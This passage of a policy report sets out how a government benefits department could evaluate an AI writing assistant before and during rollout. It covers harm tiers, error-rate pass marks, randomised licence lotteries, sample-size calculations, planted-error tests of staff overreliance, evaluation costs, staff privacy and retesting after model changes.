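7. Test for inappropriate outputs, unequal effects and exposed information, starting before launch.
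8. Keep an incident log.
9. Publish the results, then repeat the key tests after a model change and in live use.

### Ranking tasks by harm

For its observed sessions, the Department for Business and Trade chose the tasks with the largest or smallest time savings in the diaries, which made sense for checking those savings. A pilot that measures safety should instead start with the tasks in which a mistake would do the most damage.

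The UK Government's evaluation guidance suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people assume that the project has failed and propose plausible reasons. Caseworkers might say that a letter gave the wrong appeal deadline and a family lost its chance to appeal. The department can then sort tasks into three levels:

- **Low harm:** tidying up an email or listing ideas, where a mistake costs a colleague a few minutes.
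- **Medium harm:** minutes and internal briefings, where a mistake could mislead a manager but somebody can probably put it right.
- **High harm:** case summaries and decision letters, where a mistake could cost a family money or its home.

Caseworkers could use the assistant for low- and medium-harm tasks from the first day. For high-harm tasks, they should use it only on closed files until they have passed the first planted-error test.

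### Setting pass marks

Australia's stated aim for its trial did not include a limit on errors. A department that sets its limits after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones it has already met.

The limits for the assistant and for its users depend on each other. Suppose the department will tolerate an assistant's error in no more than 3% of letters, and expects 9% of summaries to contain one. Then:

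highest acceptable overreliance rate = 3% ÷ 9% = one third

That is a demanding standard, given that doctors in the patient-message experiment sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The department should decide in advance what it would do if the standard isn't met. For example, it could keep using the assistant for emails and minutes while developers make summaries easier to check.

The department also needs to set a limit on any increase in the share of finished letters that contain errors, whatever caused them. Suppose it decides that four more faulty letters in every 100 would be too many. It should expand the pilot only if the top of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is below 4 percentage points. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small pilot can easily miss a large increase.

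The table gives illustrative limits for the high-harm tasks:

| Measure | Instrument | Sample | Owner | Result that would stop or narrow the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in finished letters | Blind marking | 1,230 from each group | Evaluation team | Stop if errors have clearly increased; narrow to lower-harm tasks if a 4-point increase remains possible |
| Serious errors | The same marking, plus a review of each case | The same letters | Head of casework quality | Suspend the task if two share a cause linked to the assistant |
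| Errors in summaries | Marking against the case file | 350 summaries | Evaluation team | Narrow if this rate × the overreliance rate exceeds 3% |
| Overreliance | Planted errors | 200 errors per round, 100 staff | Evaluation team | Keep off live cases if staff accept more than a third |
| Needless rejection | Sound summaries in the same test | 400 per round | Product manager | Redesign if staff reject more than 20% |
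| Inappropriate outputs | Provocation test | 40 requests, 59 runs each | Testers outside the product team | Delay the task if any output could lead to unlawful treatment |
| Unequal effects | Paired files | 400 pairs | Equality lead | Stop summaries if one group loses decisive facts significantly more often |
| Exposed information | Decoy documents | 40 decoys, three accounts | Security lead | Switch off search in that location if any restricted decoy appears |
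| Incidents | Log | All users | Risk owner outside the rollout team | Suspend the task the same day after serious harm |
| Net time saved | Start and finish times, plus rework | The marked letters | Evaluation team | Do not renew if the saving is below 16 minutes a week |

The National Audit Office tells committees to ask whether someone manages the risks of scaling across the whole organisation, not just within the pilot. If each measure has a named owner, the committee knows whom to ask. Owners of safety measures should be able to suspend a task without permission from whoever is promoting the assistant.

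The department should publish this table, its marking rules and its analysis plan before launch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines for trials that compare people with and without AI, recommends this kind of public registration. It also says that researchers who must change a measure mid-trial should report the results under both versions. The guidelines draw on long-established methods, but the paper acknowledges that the full set's effect on study quality hasn't yet been tested.

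### The lottery and the baseline

With 1,500 applicants and 1,000 licences, the department can allocate the licences by lottery and use the 500 people who miss out as a comparison group. Before the draw, it should ask all 1,500 about their experience with AI and their interest in the assistant, whereas DWP asked about interest only after people had used Copilot. It can then hold separate draws for experienced and inexperienced staff, so that the licence and comparison groups contain similar proportions of each.

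Randomised trials of AI are now fairly common. The Center for Global Development counted about 900 trials registered in the first half of 2026 in two registries for economics and development research. Trials of interventions that use AI were on track to make up one in five, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier.

A lottery for access won't work if everyone already has the assistant, which is increasingly likely now that office software often includes one. In that case, the UK Government's guidance suggests randomly choosing who receives training or encouragement to use it. This measures the effect of the encouragement, which will be smaller than the effect of the assistant if some people ignore the encouragement or others use the assistant without it.

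Experts should mark 300 letters from the month before launch to provide a baseline, which the trade department's pilot lacked. If 8% of the letters contain a mistake, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points.

The baseline may also show that the pass mark is too loose. If caseworkers make mistakes in only 3 of every 100 letters, allowing mistakes in another 4 would more than double the number of families who receive an incorrect letter. The department should then choose a tighter limit and a larger sample before launch, and publish the reason.

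### How many letters to mark

The department wants to be able to tell an error rate of 8% from one of 12%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The usual formula is:

letters per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.08 and *p*₂ = 0.12, this gives about 880 letters per group.

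That assumes the letters are independent, but five letters by one careless caseworker provide less information than five letters by different caseworkers. If each caseworker supplies *m* letters and the correlation between one caseworker's letters is *r*, the department has to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five letters each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each group needs about 1,230 letters from 246 caseworkers.

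Asking more people for fewer letters reduces the marking:

| Letters per person | Letters per group | Staff per group | Marking hours, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 880 | 587 |
| 2 | 970 | 484 | 645 |
| 5 | 1,230 | 246 | 821 |
| 10 | 1,670 | 167 | 1,115 |

The hours assume 20 minutes per letter. Using two letters per person instead of five would take fewer hours, but nearly all 500 people in the comparison group would need to have suitable letters. Using five allows for some people being on leave, off sick or changing jobs.

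The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, because published pilots provide little basis for a better one. If it is 0.2, the department needs about 1,580 letters per group. The department can estimate the correlation from the baseline if it takes several letters from each person. It should publish the figure so that the next department doesn't have to guess.

If the true error rate is 8% with or without the assistant, the confidence interval will extend about 2.5 points either side of the measured difference, and the department will have about an 87% chance of ruling out a 4-point increase. The assistant would pass if the measured increase were below about 1.4 points, and the rollout would stop if it were above about 2.7. For a measured increase between those figures, the department should keep the assistant off high-harm tasks and mark more letters.

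A 5% limit on false alarms is a better choice for this pilot than the 0.5% that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI. The stricter limit is sensible for a researcher announcing a discovery, but when the claim is that a tool harms people, missing a real effect can be worse than raising a false alarm. With the same number of letters, a 0.5% limit would give the department only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 12%, compared with 80% under the 5% limit.

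The sample is still too small to reliably detect changes in the rate of rare errors. If serious errors doubled from 1% of letters to 2%, the pilot would miss the change more often than not. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,240 letters per group. The design in the table therefore includes a review of every serious error instead of relying on a comparison of rates.

Low use would also make a rise in errors harder to detect. Suppose caseworkers used the assistant for 64% of their letters, the same as the share of the trade department's licence-holders who used Copilot in an average week, and it raised the error rate in those letters from 8% to 12%. The error rate across all their letters would be only 10.6%, and the pilot would need about 2,800 letters per group to detect the increase.

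Randomising by case could solve this. The UK Government's guidance describes a version in which officers see an AI system's results for only some of the applications they assess. If every licence-holder received a summary for a random half of their cases, the department could compare each person's work with and without one. This design would need about 790 letters in each half, a third less marking than the main design. The guidance warns that switching back and forth may confuse staff, and habits from one type of case may carry over to the other. Randomising by case is a good option for summaries that appear automatically, but it would be hard to enforce for an assistant that staff can open whenever they like.

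### Marking without changing the pilot

The department should take the letters directly from its case system rather than ask staff to send them in. The trade department's diaries had a response rate of only 32%. If the same share of the 500 people in each group sent in their letters, the department would have 800 letters per group and only about a 62% chance of detecting the rise to 12%. Staff might also choose their best letters to send.

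In the Home Office's pilot, specialists removed flawed summaries before caseworkers saw them. The benefits department should instead check letters after caseworkers finish them, so that it tests the arrangement it plans to launch. Before a letter goes out, an expert marks it, records any error and corrects it. The family receives the corrected letter, while the results show what the caseworker would have sent.

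This delays the sampled letters, so the department needs enough markers to finish within a day or two. Caseworkers may also take less care if they think someone will catch their mistakes. The department can reduce this risk by not revealing which letters it will sample.

Markers shouldn't know which group a letter came from, and a second expert should mark a tenth of the sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests setting a minimum level of agreement, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the experts' agreement is below the minimum on the first 50 letters, the department should clarify the marking rules before it pays to have another 2,400 marked.

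For 350 of the letters written with the assistant, experts should also mark the original summary against the case file. The department can then see which errors in the summary the caseworker caught and which reached the letter.

This depends on the department being able to retrieve individual outputs. The trade department's Copilot dashboard had no data on individual licence-holders. A department should check what records the vendor provides before signing the contract, because it can't recreate them afterwards.

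### Planting errors early and late

The first planted-error test should be in the second week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so an early test may let the department correct bad habits before they set in. The second test, in the sixth month, would show whether staff have become less careful.

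For each round, the department chooses 100 licence-holders at random. Each completes letters for six closed cases, and the summaries for two of those cases contain a planted error. With 200 planted errors per round, the department could measure an overreliance rate of one third to within about 7 percentage points. If the rate rose from 40% to 54% between the two rounds, the department would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change.

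Fixing an error in the test should take as much effort as it does in real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A test in which caseworkers only have to click "wrong" could make them look more careful than they are. Testing only the assistant's keenest users could make caseworkers as a whole look less careful than they are.

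Markers should score each planted error separately. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a language model's output can be partly correct. A caseworker might fix a wrong date in a summary but not notice that the summary leaves out a social worker's letter. Counting that summary as "corrected" would hide the error they missed.

The department could also ask 20 of the 100 caseworkers to read the file and record a decision before they see the summary. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that counts only the cases in which someone was right at first and then changed to the system's wrong answer. This separates errors the assistant caused from those the caseworker would have made anyway. Deciding first takes longer and makes people read more carefully, so the department should report the results for these 20 caseworkers separately.

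### Testing for other harms

The department should begin the provocation, decoy and paired-file tests before launch, on the version of the assistant that staff will use. Participants in Australia's trial found exposed files by chance. Testers can find many of these problems while ten people have access instead of 1,000. After each failure, the department should also look for the same mistake elsewhere, such as faulty permissions on other folders.

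The incident log starts on launch day. Its owner should review it weekly and suspend a task after serious harm, without waiting for the evaluation. The department should analyse the main comparison of letters only once, when the sample is complete. If evaluators tested for a difference every week and stopped at the first significant one, the chance of a false positive would be well above 5%.

### Publishing and repeating the tests

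HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, Britain's central guidance on evaluation, covers publication, openness and transparency. For this pilot, the department should publish the number of letters marked, the number with each type of error, the marking rules and the version of the assistant. It should do this within three months, even if the full analysis isn't ready.

Common measures would make the results more useful to others. The trade department says its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, because each had different methods and priorities. Departments could at least agree on how to count an omission, even if their pass marks differ.

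After the pilot, the department should check 300 finished letters for errors every quarter, one per person. It could investigate if 33 or more contain an error. If the true error rate were still 8%, each check would have roughly a 4% chance of raising a false alarm. If the rate had risen to 12%, each check would have a nearly 75% chance of detecting the increase.

The Ministry of Justice's data on Justice Transcribe show why regular marking is worth the effort. The ministry's *Justice transcribe report 2 june 2026* warns that its ratings come from users who chose to respond and may not represent other users. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* reports that the ministry's estimate of time saved does not account for differences in meeting length, meeting type or how staff use the tool. These caveats are useful, but readers still have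 no error rate for a tool used in more than a million meetings.

The department should also keep 200 closed cases as a permanent test set and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model or developers change its instructions. Marking the new summaries would take about 67 hours. If the department finds new kinds of error, or a much lower error rate that could make staff complacent, it should also repeat the planted-error test.

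### What it would cost

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Marking 300 baseline letters | 100 |
| Marking 2,460 finished letters | 820 |
| Marking a tenth of them again | 82 |
| Marking 350 summaries against the files | 117 |
| Two planted-error tests, including staff time | 660 |
| Provocation, decoy and paired-file tests | 170 |
| Incident log, analysis and publication | 300 |
| Total | About 2,250 |

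The estimate for the planted-error test is based on 25 minutes of staff time per case, plus 160 hours to prepare the files and check the letters. The estimate of 170 hours for the other tests is based on having software compare all 400 pairs of files and experts check the 100 pairs most likely to differ.

The median civil service salary was £35,680 in March 2025, and Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* reports a 6% rise in the latest figures. With pension contributions and other employment costs, that is roughly £32 an hour. Experienced markers would cost more, and at £40 an hour the evaluation would cost about £90,000.

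Bechtle's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a listing on the British government's purchasing site, gives a price of £286.53 per licence per year, or about £287,000 for 1,000 licences. At that price, the evaluation would add 31% to the first year's licence bill. Core Technology Systems' *Copilot Licenses* (2026) lists a maximum government price of £363.90, which is almost certainly annual. Its notes say that prices are monthly unless otherwise specified, but £363.90 a month would be about 15 times Bechtle's price. At the maximum price, the evaluation would add 25% to the bill.

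These estimates depend mainly on the marking time. If experts need 40 minutes for each letter or summary instead of 20, the total rises to about £135,000, or 47% of the licence bill at Bechtle's price. A second language model could do some of the marking, as long as experts check a sample of its verdicts.

The licences are cheap compared with the work they affect, even when evaluation adds a third to the bill. At £32 an hour, a caseworker has to save about 12 minutes a week to cover the cost of a licence, or 16 minutes with the evaluation included.

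Errors could take up far more staff time than the evaluation. If 1,000 caseworkers each write five letters a week, they send about 220,000 a year. A 4-point rise in the error rate would mean 8,800 more wrong letters. If each took 300 minutes of staff time to fix, as in the earlier example, the total would be 44,000 hours, nearly 20 times as many as the evaluation would take. The department may well find no increase in errors, but the evaluation would be a modest use of staff time given that risk.

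### A version for a team of 50

A team of 50 can't justify 2,250 hours of evaluation. It could give licences to 25 people chosen at random and to the other 25 three months later. An expert from another team would mark five letters from each person. Everyone in the first group would take one planted-error test with six cases. The team would also run a short provocation test, plant decoys and keep a log.

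This would take about 250 hours and cost £10,000, compared with £14,300 a year for 50 licences. Borrowing test cases and marking rules from a larger department would reduce the cost.

With 125 letters per group, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 8% to about 23%. If the rate rose to 12%, the team would miss the increase about six times in seven. A single test with 50 planted errors would estimate an overreliance rate of one third only to within about 14 percentage points, and it couldn't show whether staff became less careful over time. The pilot would also be too small to compare groups of staff or detect rare serious errors.

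A small pilot can therefore show that an assistant is very bad, but can't show that it is safe for high-harm work. If the tests find no major problem, the team could use the assistant for emails and minutes, and wait for better evidence before using it for decision letters.

Teams could also combine their results. If ten teams of 50 used the same assistant, task and marking rules, they would have 250 people in each group, just enough for the full comparison. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* describes a shared, regularly updated guide to evaluating generative AI tools in stages. A similar guide for government, with a common set of test cases, would save small teams from designing everything themselves.

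### Delay, privacy and changing models

The lottery causes no delay when there are more applicants than licences. If only 1,000 people apply, however, the department would have to hold back some licences to create a comparison group. Making 300 people wait three months would lose about 7,600 hours of saved time if each would have saved 24 minutes a day, the estimate from the trade department's diaries, and that is more than three times the hours the evaluation takes.

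This is a serious objection, although the 24-minute figure comes from participants' own estimates. The National Audit Office says that neither government nor business has yet seen the substantial financial savings promised from AI productivity. The department could halve the delay by collecting all five letters in six weeks, or avoid it by randomising cases instead of people. It can also run the baseline and early safety tests while it completes its security checks.

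Staff privacy is harder to protect. Requests to an assistant can reveal a caseworker's dyslexia, a family problem or a complaint about a manager. Staff may stop using the assistant for sensitive purposes if they think a manager will read everything they type. Staff with disabilities could lose the most.

But evaluators can read a sample instead of everything. At the trade department's average of 72 actions per user over three months, 1,000 people would take 72,000 actions, and a sample of 350 would cover about one in 200. The department running the pilot should remove names before marking, keep the sample away from line managers, delete it on a fixed date and promise not to use it in performance reviews. It could also let staff withhold sampled conversations, but it should publish how many they withhold, since people may be most reluctant to share their mistakes.

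The model may have changed by the time the pilot's results appear. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on trials of this kind, identifies standard sets of tasks and careful recording of versions as emerging solutions to the problems these trials face. The permanent test set provides a standard set of tasks here, so when a new model arrives, the department can run the same cases again in days instead of starting another six-month pilot.

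*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial. A department that builds its own assistant may be able to do this, but one that buys Copilot usually can't stop Microsoft updating it. A department in that position should record the date of every output and collect letters from both groups in the same weeks. The result will be an average across several versions, but the comparison between staff with and without the product will still be fair.

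### When drafting is low-risk

When staff only want help with the tone of an email, an expert doesn't need to mark 1,230 emails, so the department could skip the blind marking and planted errors. It should still keep an incident log and use decoys, because the assistant's search can expose a confidential file whatever the user is writing.

An assistant licensed for emails can usually be used on case files too. A caseworker who finds it helpful for one will probably try it on the other, especially when there is a backlog. The department should therefore check what staff use the assistant for by sorting a random sample of 350 requests into the three levels of harm. If more than 5% involve high-harm tasks, the department should block those uses or run the full tests.
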